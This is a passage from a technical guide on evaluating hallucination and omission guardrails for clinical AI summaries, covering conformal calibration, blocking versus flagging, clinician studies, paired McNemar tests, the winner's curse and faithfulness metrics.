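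Calibration is harder with two thresholds. CARE tests pairs of thresholds from a fixed grid of 441 in a preset order, starting with the most permissive. It stops at the first pair that it cannot show, with 95% confidence, to keep the average share of unlisted omissions within the target. From the pairs that passed, it uses the one that gives the reader the fewest sentences to check. With a 15% target, this takes at least 19 calibration documents. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated test for absence, the average share of unlisted omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%. A team that adds a filter after calibration to cut false alarms can therefore lose the protection that calibration gave.

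### Results on five kinds of document

At the 15% target, the share of test summaries with a missed hallucination averaged between 5.7% and 12.8%, depending on the dataset. The average share of unlisted omissions was between 2.0% and 10.4%. Both controls therefore met the target on all five datasets, but the amount of checking they required varied widely:

| Source documents | Summary sentences flagged | Hallucinations caught | Source sentences listed | Omissions caught |
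|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 13.7% | 87.5% | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 13.5% | 85.7% | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 24.4% | 82.9% | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| All notes from an admission | 22.6% | 94.9% | 65.7% | 90.9% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 86.2% | 72.2% | 92.1% |

GPT-5 labelled only 4.4% to 8.5% of summary sentences as hallucinations, which implies that between about half and nearly four-fifths of the flags were false alarms. This rate is tolerable for hallucinations because there were only between one and eight flags per summary.

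The load is much heavier for omissions in long records. An admission record had 359 sentences on average, and CARE listed 236 of them. A summary saves a clinician little time if they still have to read two-thirds of the record. About 19% of the listed sentences repeated content already listed from the same admission, so the display could merge them. Shortening the list further depends mainly on how well the judge can distinguish an omission from a sentence that the summary covers or doesn't need.

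A poor judge can meet the target by flagging every sentence, which makes it useless. The small model Qwen3.5-4B let no hallucinations through on the two datasets where Bedi and colleagues tried it, because calibration set its threshold so high that it flagged everything. The share of sentences flagged also depends on which model writes the summaries. For doctor–patient conversations, CARE flagged 13.7% of the sentences written by Llama 3.3 70B but 62.0% of those written by GPT-5. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the judge rates more of the newer models' sentences as only partly supported. The light load in the table may therefore not apply to a system with a current summariser.

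Developers often choose the threshold with the best F1 instead. F1 sets no limit on missed errors, so the threshold that maximizes it may raise few flags and miss many errors. Bedi and colleagues tested this approach with three other checkers on all five datasets, for hallucinations and omissions separately. The F1 threshold failed to meet the 15% target in 22 of the 30 cases. With the checker AlignScore on admission records, 71.3% of summaries contained a missed hallucination, compared with 13.8% after calibration. The common default threshold of 0.5 did little better, failing to meet the hallucination target in five of seven cases.

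### Blocking and deleting under the same target

Calibration can also set the threshold for withholding an entire output. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses it to decide when a model should answer "I don't know". Bedi and colleagues applied the idea to summaries, using the same rule and 15% target as for CARE's hallucination flags. One version withheld a summary if its lowest sentence score was at or below the threshold, and another used the average score.

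Depending on the version and the dataset, blocking withheld 28% to 84% of summaries, while CARE flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. The version based on the lowest score withheld the most on doctor–patient conversations (83.6%). Across the five datasets, it withheld 6% to 73% of the summaries that contained no hallucination. The final assessment of quality has to count all the withheld summaries.

The comparison favours flagging, but it treats a flagged error as harmless. A flagged hallucination still does harm if the reader ignores the flag, whereas one in a blocked summary never reaches the reader. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied the blocking of AI predictions, not summaries, for clinicians. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from trusting the AI too readily, but clinicians missed a condition in more cases.

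Calibrated deletion can meet its target by deleting every claim, because the usual measure counts an output as factual if no false claims remain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on biographies written from Wikipedia pages, mathematics problems and search questions. At strict targets, it removed most of the true claims and often left outputs that were empty or useless. Rehman (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, found the same trade-off with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. As the target became stricter, more answers were fully supported, but answers kept fewer claims and more were empty. A team that calibrates a deletion guardrail should therefore also count the empty summaries.

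### What clinicians did with the flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested CARE with three clinicians, all co-authors, who completed 75 reviews in total. In each review, the clinician read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary. Whether CARE's flags appeared was decided at random, and they appeared in 37 reviews.

| | Without CARE | With CARE |
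|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or listed by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

In the main result, the share of omissions counted as found rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with no extra time. An omission counted as found if CARE listed it, even if the clinician did nothing about it. Omissions that CARE listed and the clinician did not highlight account for 18.7 points of the 28.6-point rise. The other 9.9 points come from clinicians finding more omissions themselves, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

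There is no evidence that CARE improved the final summaries, which clinicians did not score. Based on GPT-5's relabelling of 70 edited summaries, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. The hallucination flags had no clear effect either. With CARE on the screen, clinicians removed or rewrote 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones.

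The flags came from an earlier version of CARE, which caught only 56.7% of the omissions, and fewer than one in five of the sentences it flagged were real omissions. The current version might help more. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so used the flags less, which shows that their value depends on how a person works. The study supports the modest claim that CARE can show a clinician more omissions without slowing the review.

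### What the guarantee does not cover

CARE's target applies to an average over many documents and does not guarantee a result for any particular one. In the doctor–patient conversations, CARE failed to list an average of only 5.7% of a document's omissions, but in the worst 5% of documents it failed to list at least half. In the three sets of long documents, 56% to 94% of documents had at least one omission that CARE did not list. A team that cannot accept a single missed allergy would need a different target, and meeting it on long records would mean showing the reader even more of the source.

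The average can also hide poor results for one group. Suppose a hospital summarises 900 notes from ordinary visits and 100 from visits with an interpreter. If 10% of the summaries in the first group and 60% in the second contain a missed hallucination, the overall rate is 15% and the guardrail meets its target.

The guarantee no longer holds when the documents change. In Bedi and colleagues' tests, the share of summaries with a missed hallucination rose from 12.7% with a random split to 17.5% when they calibrated on the shorter admission records and tested on the longer ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested a harsher change in their deletion experiments, replacing some true claims in the test outputs with plausible false ones. The share of fully factual outputs fell well below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought it back up but left far more outputs empty.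 A new summariser or note template could have a similar effect in a clinic, so the team should recalibrate after either.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. CARE limits only the errors that GPT-5 detects, and in a sample of doctor–patient conversations GPT-5 detected about half of the hallucinations that two clinicians marked. CARE's thresholds still flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences that the clinicians identified across 46 documents, although most of those documents were also used for calibration. The results for omissions were less certain. In the same conversations, CARE failed to list 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the target.

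A stricter or looser standard for what counts as an error can change the error rate far more than adjusting a threshold can. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial products that draft clinical notes from consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard. A target of 15% therefore means little until the team has written down what counts as an error and who decides.

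### When fewer flags are an improvement

Teams often try to make a guardrail more useful by making it flag less. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) does this for a guardrail that checks AI-drafted replies to patients' messages at Stanford Health Care. In the basic version, a language model reads the patient's message, the draft and details from the medical record, then reports any errors. The improved version also receives up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies.

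On 1,570 messages, the basic version flagged 350 drafts and the improved one flagged 307. The drop is progress only if the lost flags were false alarms, and nobody had established which drafts contained errors. If the improved version missed 43 more errors, it would be more dangerous even though it looked more efficient.

A physician's review of 100 of the messages gives a partial answer. The physician assigned detailed error codes to each draft, and a draft could have several. Judged against those codes, the improved version made 75 false reports, down from 102, and 59 correct ones, up from 30. By this count, it was both more precise and more sensitive than the earlier version.

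The improved version looks less reassuring when whole messages are counted. The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100 drafts, while the basic version flagged 43 drafts and the improved version flagged 36. The improved version therefore left at least 21 faulty drafts unflagged, compared with at least 14 for the basic version. The published results don't show how many faulty drafts were flagged by the basic version but not by the improved one. The two sets of figures are consistent, because the improved version could find more of the errors in the drafts it flagged and still flag fewer faulty drafts. The sample contained equal numbers of messages with and without a guardrail flag, so its error rate doesn't apply to ordinary messages.

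Clinicians can't be relied on to catch what the guardrail misses. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors.

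## Measuring whether the targeted error has fallen

Once the guardrail's settings are fixed, a team can test on new documents whether the targeted error has become rarer. The baseline and the guarded system summarise the same documents, and people mark the summaries that contain the error without knowing which system wrote them. Comparing the two summaries of each document shows where the guardrail removed the error and where it introduced it, as well as the overall change in the number of faulty summaries.

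### Defining the error and grading its severity

The definition should be precise enough that two people who read the same summary reach the same verdict. "Inaccurate statement" is too vague. The clinic could instead count a summary as faulty if it names a drug, diagnosis or test result that the note doesn't support. It should also write down how labellers should treat reasonable inferences.

In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the reviewing standard had a large effect on the error rate. The same model confirmed 9.3% of a set of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, with nothing else changed.

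The standard also affects comparisons between systems, even when it is the same for all of them. Among the three products in the audit, the highest share of suspected errors confirmed was 4.5 times the lowest under the strict standard but 1.2 times under the lenient one, and two products swapped ranks. A guardrail that removes most invented drugs could therefore look almost useless if labellers also count every fact under the wrong heading as an error.

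Fox and colleagues sort errors into three grades. A critical error would plausibly change what a clinician does or put the patient at risk. A supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. In Mrs Okafor's summary, the invented antibiotic and the missing penicillin allergy would both be critical, while wrongly giving the day of her visit as Tuesday would probably be peripheral.

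Engineers use a finer scheme called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). They list the ways a product can fail and score each for how often it happens, how bad the result is and how likely someone is to notice in time. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to clinical summaries. Eight experts drew up a list of failures, the final version of which has 14 kinds, and the team set a five-point scale for each score. Reviewers then tried the scheme on 36 discharge summaries that the open model GPT-OSS 120B had written from the records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. After two rounds, their agreement was moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on severity and detectability. Four patients are too few to show how well the scheme works across the variety of a hospital's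 records, and agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the scores predict harm.

In a guardrail test, the most useful addition is a measure of how easily readers can detect each error. The night doctor might question an antibiotic for a patient with a clear X-ray, but would have no hint from the summary that it had left out an allergy. A guardrail that removes obvious fabrications but causes omissions readers can't notice could leave them worse off, even if the total number of errors falls.

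Users of FMECA often multiply the three scores into a single number. Reporting them separately is better, because a fault with severity 5 and occurrence 1 gets the same product as one with severity 1 and occurrence 5. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy, cites a study that found these products varied by a factor of ten, even among experienced assessors. Assessors also have trouble separating how often an error occurs from how often someone catches it.

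People can disagree about the top grade in particular. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit by Fox and colleagues, describes a clinician grading 20 facts, already graded by two models, by how serious it would be to leave them out. The grades matched for 14 facts and were never more than one step apart, but the clinician called only three of the models' seven critical facts critical. By contrast, when a physician regraded 20 errors from the audit, all four disagreements were towards a higher grade. A team should therefore have at least two people grade every error that might be critical.

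Grading errors by severity can change the impression that a count gives. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compares narratives written by physicians and by a language model for 100 hospital stays. The model's narratives were more likely to contain errors, and their mean score for potential harm was higher (0.84 against 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 7), but only one of them scored 4 or higher.

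### Running both systems on the same documents

The test documents should be a random sample of those the system will summarise in use, including the long and messy ones. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 43.4% of notes on recorded mock consultations in UK primary care had a confirmed failure. The share was 28.3% for US outpatient encounters and 18.3% for scenarios the researchers wrote with deliberate traps. Documents invented for a test can therefore be easier than more natural ones, even when they are designed to be hard.

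*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation. Only two of the studies tested a system on data from outside the institutions or populations used to develop it, and only one analysed the harm that errors could do to patients.

Both systems must use the same model version, instructions, temperature and length limit, except where the guardrail changes them. If the guardrail works on finished text, it should receive the baseline's draft, so that any difference between the two versions comes from the guardrail.

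A summary generated with an added instruction can differ from the original by chance. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. A team that tests an instruction should therefore also run the baseline twice and count how many summaries go from sound to faulty without the guardrail.

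A labeller who knows which summaries the guardrail has treated may search them less thoroughly, so the team removes the system names and shuffles the treated and untreated summaries together before labelling. Two people label each summary separately, and a senior colleague settles disagreements. If the guardrail left a summary unchanged, the team uses one label for both versions, because labelling the same text twice could make a labeller's inconsistency look like a repair or a new error.

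Labellers should search whole summaries for errors instead of checking a list of suspected ones. Fox and colleagues gave clinicians lists of suspected errors, some of which their reviewing models had confirmed and others rejected. A physician on the research team judged 29 of 30 items to be genuine errors, and an independent clinician judged all 16 on another list to be genuine. The rejected items may really have been errors, or clinicians may tend to accept whatever someone has flagged, and the study's design can't show which. A language model can do the labelling more cheaply, but only after people have measured how often it is wrong.

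Each summary should count once, as faulty or sound, because errors cluster. In the audit, 18 findings of a product recording illnesses against the wrong family member all came from a single consultation. The discovery method also found some errors several times, so the 618 confirmed findings represented roughly 265 distinct errors. Test documents about the same patient are not independent either. Fox and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole consultations when they calculated their intervals, and a team can resample by patient in the same way.

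### A worked test with 400 documents

Suppose a hospital runs both systems on 400 documents and the guardrail withholds no summaries. The baseline produces 40 faulty summaries (10%) and the guarded system 16 (4%). The pairs divide like this:

| | Guarded summary faulty | Guarded summary sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline summary faulty** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Baseline summary sound** | 6 | 354 | 360 |
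| **Total** | 16 | 384 | 400 |

In 364 pairs, the summaries either both contain the targeted error or both lack it, so these pairs give no evidence about the direction of change. Of the other 36, the guardrail removed the error in 30 pairs and introduced it in 6.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, starts by assuming that the guardrail makes no difference, so a changed pair is as likely to be a new fault as a repair. The chance of exactly k new faults among 36 changed pairs is then C(36, k) ÷ 2³⁶, where C(36, k) is the number of ways to pick k pairs out of 36. Adding these chances for every k from 0 to 6 gives 2,391,496 ÷ 68,719,476,736, or about 0.000035. The test doubles this figure to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, giving a two-sided p-value of about 0.00007. A guardrail with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about seven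 times in 100,000 tests.

The p-value doesn't give the size of the fall, but we can estimate it by scoring each document +1 if the guardrail repaired its summary, −1 if it spoiled it and 0 if the summary's status didn't change. The mean score is (30 − 6) ÷ 400 = 0.06, a fall of 6 percentage points. The variance of the scores is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, 36/400 − 0.06² = 0.0864. The standard error of the mean is √(0.0864/400) = 0.0147, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 8.9 points. The guardrail almost certainly reduces the error, but a hospital that needs a fall of at least 5 points can't yet be sure it has one.

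Different versions of McNemar's test can disagree when few pairs change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children tested for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact test, used above, gives p = 0.070. The mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, gives 0.039.

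Fagerland and colleagues compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, where the false-positive rate was supposed to be at most 5%. The exact test's rate never rose above 3.7%, so it is more cautious than necessary and misses some real changes. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, and it detected more real changes. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both the exact test and the large-sample version with a "continuity correction", which are the two versions in the software library *evalci* (2026). With 36 changed pairs split 30 to 6, the choice of version doesn't matter, since the mid-p value is 0.00004.

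### The six new faults

Comparing each summary with and without the guardrail shows that it repaired 30 of the 40 faulty summaries (75%) and spoiled 6 of the 360 sound ones (1.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 3.6%). The totals alone, 40 faulty summaries without it and 16 with it, would be the same if it had repaired 24 and spoiled none. The team should read all six spoiled summaries beside their sources to find out what went wrong. If the guardrail is an added instruction, they should also compare the six with the number of new faults in the repeated baseline run, because some may be due to chance.

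Accounting for severity can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 3 of the 30 repaired faults and 5 of the 6 new ones are critical. The guarded system then delivers 24 fewer faulty summaries but 2 more with a critical fault.

The new faults also limit where the guardrail is worth using. Suppose the hospital installs it in a clinic where only 1% of baseline summaries are faulty, and it repairs and spoils summaries at the same rates as in the test. Among 10,000 summaries, it would repair 75 of the 100 faulty ones and spoil 165 of the 9,900 sound ones, raising the error rate from 1% to 1.9%. This guardrail causes more errors than it removes whenever the baseline error rate is below about 2.2%. A test on documents chosen for their difficulty could easily hide the problem, because the guardrail would have many faults to repair and few sound summaries to spoil.

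### Eighteen versions of a clinical note system

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, followed much of this procedure while developing a real product. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which makes the product. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each and changed the prompt or the sequence of steps between experiments. Most of the consultations were mock primary care appointments. The model was GPT-4-32k-0613, which is now very old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the methods and their weaknesses are still relevant.

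Fifty doctors labelled the notes. For each note, two of them checked every sentence against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The article doesn't mention whether the doctors knew which prompt had produced a note.

| | Sentences with the error | Rate | Major errors |
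|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 of 12,999 note sentences | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences | 3.45% | 286 (16.7%) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That may be true of a single error, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so omissions could still do more harm in total.

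The rate of 1.47% also understates how many notes could be affected. The notes averaged 29 sentences, and if each of the 191 hallucinated sentences were in a different note, 42% of the 450 notes would contain one. The rate combines good prompts, bad prompts and one set of notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so it doesn't describe any single system.

Comparisons between experiments are more informative. Experiment 3 used a structured prompt with a template and style preferences, and experiment 8 used a revised version. In experiment 5, the model broke the transcript into single facts and then wrote the note from them.

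| Errors in 25 notes | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 | Experiment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

In Asgari and colleagues' study, notes had far more errors of every kind when the model extracted facts first, including 29 minor hallucinations, up from 5. They rejected the method without assessing its clinical safety any further. Extracting facts first should keep the model close to the transcript, so this result is a good reason to test even a guardrail that seems obviously helpful.

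Experiment 8 produced fewer major and minor omissions than the original prompt in experiment 1 but slightly more hallucinations, though most of the hallucinations in experiment 8 were minor. Whether this is a success depends on whether the team wanted fewer omissions, such as missing allergies, or fewer invented facts. The team therefore has to choose which error to target before it knows the results.

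The improvement from experiment 3 to experiment 8 is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The 75% fall in major hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues report is a change from four errors to one. Even if the five errors were independent, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.38, so chance could easily explain the difference. On the same assumption, p is about 0.02 for the fall in major omissions from 24 to 10, and about 0.0001 for the rise in major hallucinations from 4 to 25 in experiment 5. These two p-values are probably too small, because several errors can come from one difficult consultation. A sounder test would compare the 25 pairs of notes. The article plots the change for each pair but reports no such test.

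The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but the prompts for experiments 3 and 8 differ in several ways. The revised prompt has a new template and lets the model leave out sections with no content. It drops the statement that every decision is a matter of life or death and the instruction not to suggest causes the physician didn't mention. It also adds rules on style and content. Two of these, to record whether the patient has any drug allergies and to include all important negative findings, could reduce omissions by themselves. A team that copied only some of the changes could not expect the same result.

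### Rare errors and zero counts

In experiments 6 and 9 to 11, the model filled in a fixed data structure instead of writing free text, and Asgari and colleagues refined the model's instructions each time. Between experiments 6 and 11, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, minor omissions from 130 to 54, and hallucinations went from 4 to 3. The fall in major omissions is probably real. If at least six of the 25 notes had a major omission in experiment 6, all of those notes improved and none got worse, which gives an exact p-value of 0.03 or less.

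Asgari and colleagues write that they eliminated major omissions completely, but 25 notes are too few to establish that. If a share π of all notes would contain a major omission, the chance that n independent notes contain none is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of π at which this chance drops to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. For 25 notes, the limit is 11.3%. A system that made a major omission in one note in nine would still produce 25 notes without one about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team would need 299 notes with no major omission.

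For samples of more than 30, dividing three by the number of notes gives nearly the same limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" along with checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Finding no errors would be very weak evidence if the labellers had only skimmed the notes.

Rare errors also make it hard to show that a guardrail works. If 1% of 400 baseline summaries are faulty, the guardrail can repair at most four, and even four repairs with no new faults give an exact p-value of 0.125. With no new faults, the guardrail must make six repairs to bring the p-value below 0.05. At that error rate, a team would need about 600 documents to expect six faulty summaries, and more if the guardrail is imperfect. The team can add documents on which the baseline often fails, but it should report those results separately and use ordinary documents to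 estimate how often the guardrail spoils a sound summary.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Asgari and colleagues chose experiments 8 and 11 as the two best using the same results that had guided their changes to the prompts. As with thresholds, the best result on reused documents is partly luck. Suppose all 18 versions average four major hallucinations per 25 notes, and the counts vary independently, as counts of rare events often do. There is then an 82% chance that at least one version will make only one major hallucination or none. Testing every version on the same consultations makes the counts more alike, which would lower that chance.

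The same problem affects Asgari and colleagues' comparison with human work. They compared their two best attempts with an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. This compares the best of many attempts with an average, and the two studies may have defined errors differently. In experiment 17, where clinicians wrote the notes, they found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions.

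Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small, fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 fresh ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying banking requests and solving school maths problems, so the exact figures may not carry over to summaries.

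An apparent improvement can also be entirely false. Hu and Tang gave a newer model an already good instruction and had it look for better ones using 16 items. In the runs they had planned, the model's scores on those items rose by 12.5 points for questions and 14.1 for banking requests. On new items, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for questions and didn't change for banking requests. A developer who keeps adjusting a guardrail prompt against the same 25 notes is doing much the same thing by hand.

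McNemar's test doesn't correct for this. Hu and Tang point out that its guarantee applies only to one version, fixed in advance and tested on fresh items. Choosing the best version first and reusing the items both void that guarantee. A team that compares several versions in the final test also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026) makes this point in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, using six models that answered the same 1,497 questions. Claims that one model beats another are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

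The remedy is again to report results only on fresh documents. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, also freeze the list of candidates before the final evaluation. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. They calculate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. A guardrail test on 400 fresh documents is therefore about the right size to detect a fall of 6 points, but only if the team settles on one version before seeing the results.

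## Measuring fidelity to the source

The count of faulty summaries covers only the targeted error, so the team also scores both summaries of each test document for faithfulness and coverage. Checking every statement by hand is slow, so teams often use automatic measures, but a guardrail can change their accuracy.

### One document, scored twice

Both scores are simple fractions:

faithfulness = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

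coverage = key facts that the summary contains ÷ all key facts in the source

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own, such as "Dr Lind has stopped ramipril". People who know the reader's work should list the key facts before seeing either summary, because a list written afterwards tends to follow what the summaries contain.

Suppose a hospital record has 20 key facts, and the guardrail deletes doubtful claims from the baseline summary:

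| | Baseline | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the summary | 20 | 14 |
| Claims that the source supports | 18 | 14 |
| **Faithfulness** | **90%** | **100%** |
| Key facts in the summary | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| **Coverage** | **80%** | **60%** |

The guardrail deleted two false claims and four true ones. Measured only by faithfulness, it succeeded completely, but it also removed a quarter of the key facts in the baseline summary.

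Which summary comes out ahead depends on how the two scores are combined. The harmonic mean is 85% for the baseline and 75% for the guarded summary. A weighted average is higher for the guarded summary only if faithfulness gets more than two-thirds of the weight. The right weight depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with a missing fact, so the team should report the two scores separately.

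The team also needs a rule for empty summaries. A summary with no claims has 0% coverage, but its faithfulness is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. If the software records this as 100%, or drops the document, average faithfulness can rise every time the guardrail empties a summary.

### How the automatic measures work

The oldest measures in common use count shared words. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) compares a summary with a reference text, usually a summary written by a person:

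ROUGE-N = reference sequences of N words that also occur in the summary ÷ all sequences of N words in the reference

Suppose the reference is "Dr Lind has switched Mrs Okafor from ramipril to losartan". A summary that swaps the two drugs contains all ten words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 100%, although it reverses the treatment. "She now takes losartan instead of ramipril" is correct but scores 20%. ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of adjacent words, gives the swapped summary 67% and the correct one 0%.

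Reference summaries may be unfaithful to the source. *Faithful or Extractive?* cites a finding that almost 77% of the reference summaries in XSum, a popular collection of news articles, contain hallucinations. A system can therefore score higher on XSum by reproducing the kind of error a guardrail is meant to remove.

Entailment models are classifiers that compare meaning instead of words, estimating how likely one text is to follow from another. "Dr Lind has started an antibiotic" does not follow from a note that mentions only losartan, so it should score low. SummaC applies this test sentence by sentence, while DAE (dependency arc entailment) tests the grammatical links between words, so it can locate an error within a sentence.

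Measures of overlap with a reference summary and of entailment by the source can give opposite results. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared 12 ways of producing summaries on eight datasets: GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt and with eight reasoning strategies, plus the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5. Methods whose summaries were closer to the reference by BERTScore tended to score lower for faithfulness on AlignScore, which measures how well the source supports a text (r = −0.685, p = 0.014). GPT-5 scored highest for faithfulness and near the bottom for similarity to the reference. A team that measured only similarity might therefore reject a guardrail that made its summaries more faithful.

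Question-answering measures generate questions from the summary, answer each one from the summary and again from the source, and compare the answers. For example, the answer to "What did Dr Lind start?" is "an antibiotic" in the faulty summary and "losartan" in the note. The same method can measure coverage if the questions come from the key facts in the source. A question about the penicillin allergy would have no answer in the faulty summary.

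Claim-based measures split the summary into single claims and check each against evidence, which gives the faithfulness fraction directly. As with rewriting guardrails, the result depends on which evidence is used. If a summary of Mrs Okafor's note added that ramipril can cause a dry cough, which is true but isn't in the note, the claim would pass a check against medical references but fail one against the note.

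In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using four claim-based measures that consult outside sources. Human summaries scored higher on average on all four. When the check used only the source document, human summaries fell below the models' average on one of the five datasets, SciNews, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. A team that checks against the note should therefore count true additions separately from invented ones. Otherwise, a guardrail that removes helpful explanations would appear to have removed errors.

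LLM judges can do any of these jobs. A judge can label each claim as supported or unsupported, as in CARE, or score the whole summary against the source. Claim labels are more useful in a guardrail test because a person can check each one, whereas a faithfulness score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show which statement lowered the score.

Model judges may also favour text like their own. In the study by Liu and colleagues, all five models both wrote and judged summaries, but the main results excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries. The remaining judges preferred the human summary to any given model's in 70% to 95% of cases, close to the 66% to 90% among human raters. Including the self-judgments reversed the ranking of human and model summaries for some models and some aspects of quality. If the guardrail uses one model to rewrite another's draft, the judge should come from neither model's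 family.

### Gains that copying would also give

A guardrail can raise faithfulness just by making the model copy more, because copied text is rarely false. *Faithful or Extractive?* introduced a control curve to separate this effect from a real improvement. The curve shows how faithful a system would be if its only change were to copy more.

The researchers sorted the training examples into four groups by the share of each human summary's words that came from the source. They trained a copy of BART, a language model much smaller than current ones, on each group. The four resulting control models copied to different degrees but had nothing else to make them more faithful. People then judged the models' summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news story, the control models copied 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of their words, and their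 faithfulness was 72%, 80%, 87% and 89%. Joining these points gives the curve.

The table compares four other systems with it. The last column is a straight-line estimate between the nearest two control models.

| System | Words copied | Faithfulness | Faithfulness expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation, which drops training examples that the model finds hard to predict | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
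| Training only on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector, which picks the least copied of four candidates that pass a faithfulness check | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation beats the baseline by almost four points, but it has no clear advantage over a control model that copies equally often. The selector gains less than one point over the baseline, yet it copies far less and is the only one of the four above the curve. With 200 articles, gaps of one or two points could be chance, so the data don't show that Loss Truncation is worse than copying either.

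Summaries can also be faithful with less copying. For each article, the researchers used human judgments to pick the most faithful of the four control summaries, choosing the least copied where several tied. Faithfulness reached 98% with only 64% of words copied. The candidates often included good reworded summaries, but these were hard to find automatically.

In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) varied how much a model copied from the source without retraining it. As BART generated a summary, they multiplied the probability of each copied run of n tokens by 2^(−n²/h²), where a smaller h discourages copying more. With h = 2, a copied run of two tokens becomes half as likely and a run of four becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Inverting the factor rewards copying instead. They collected human judgments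 of 10,200 summaries, 600 for each of 17 combinations of model and setting.

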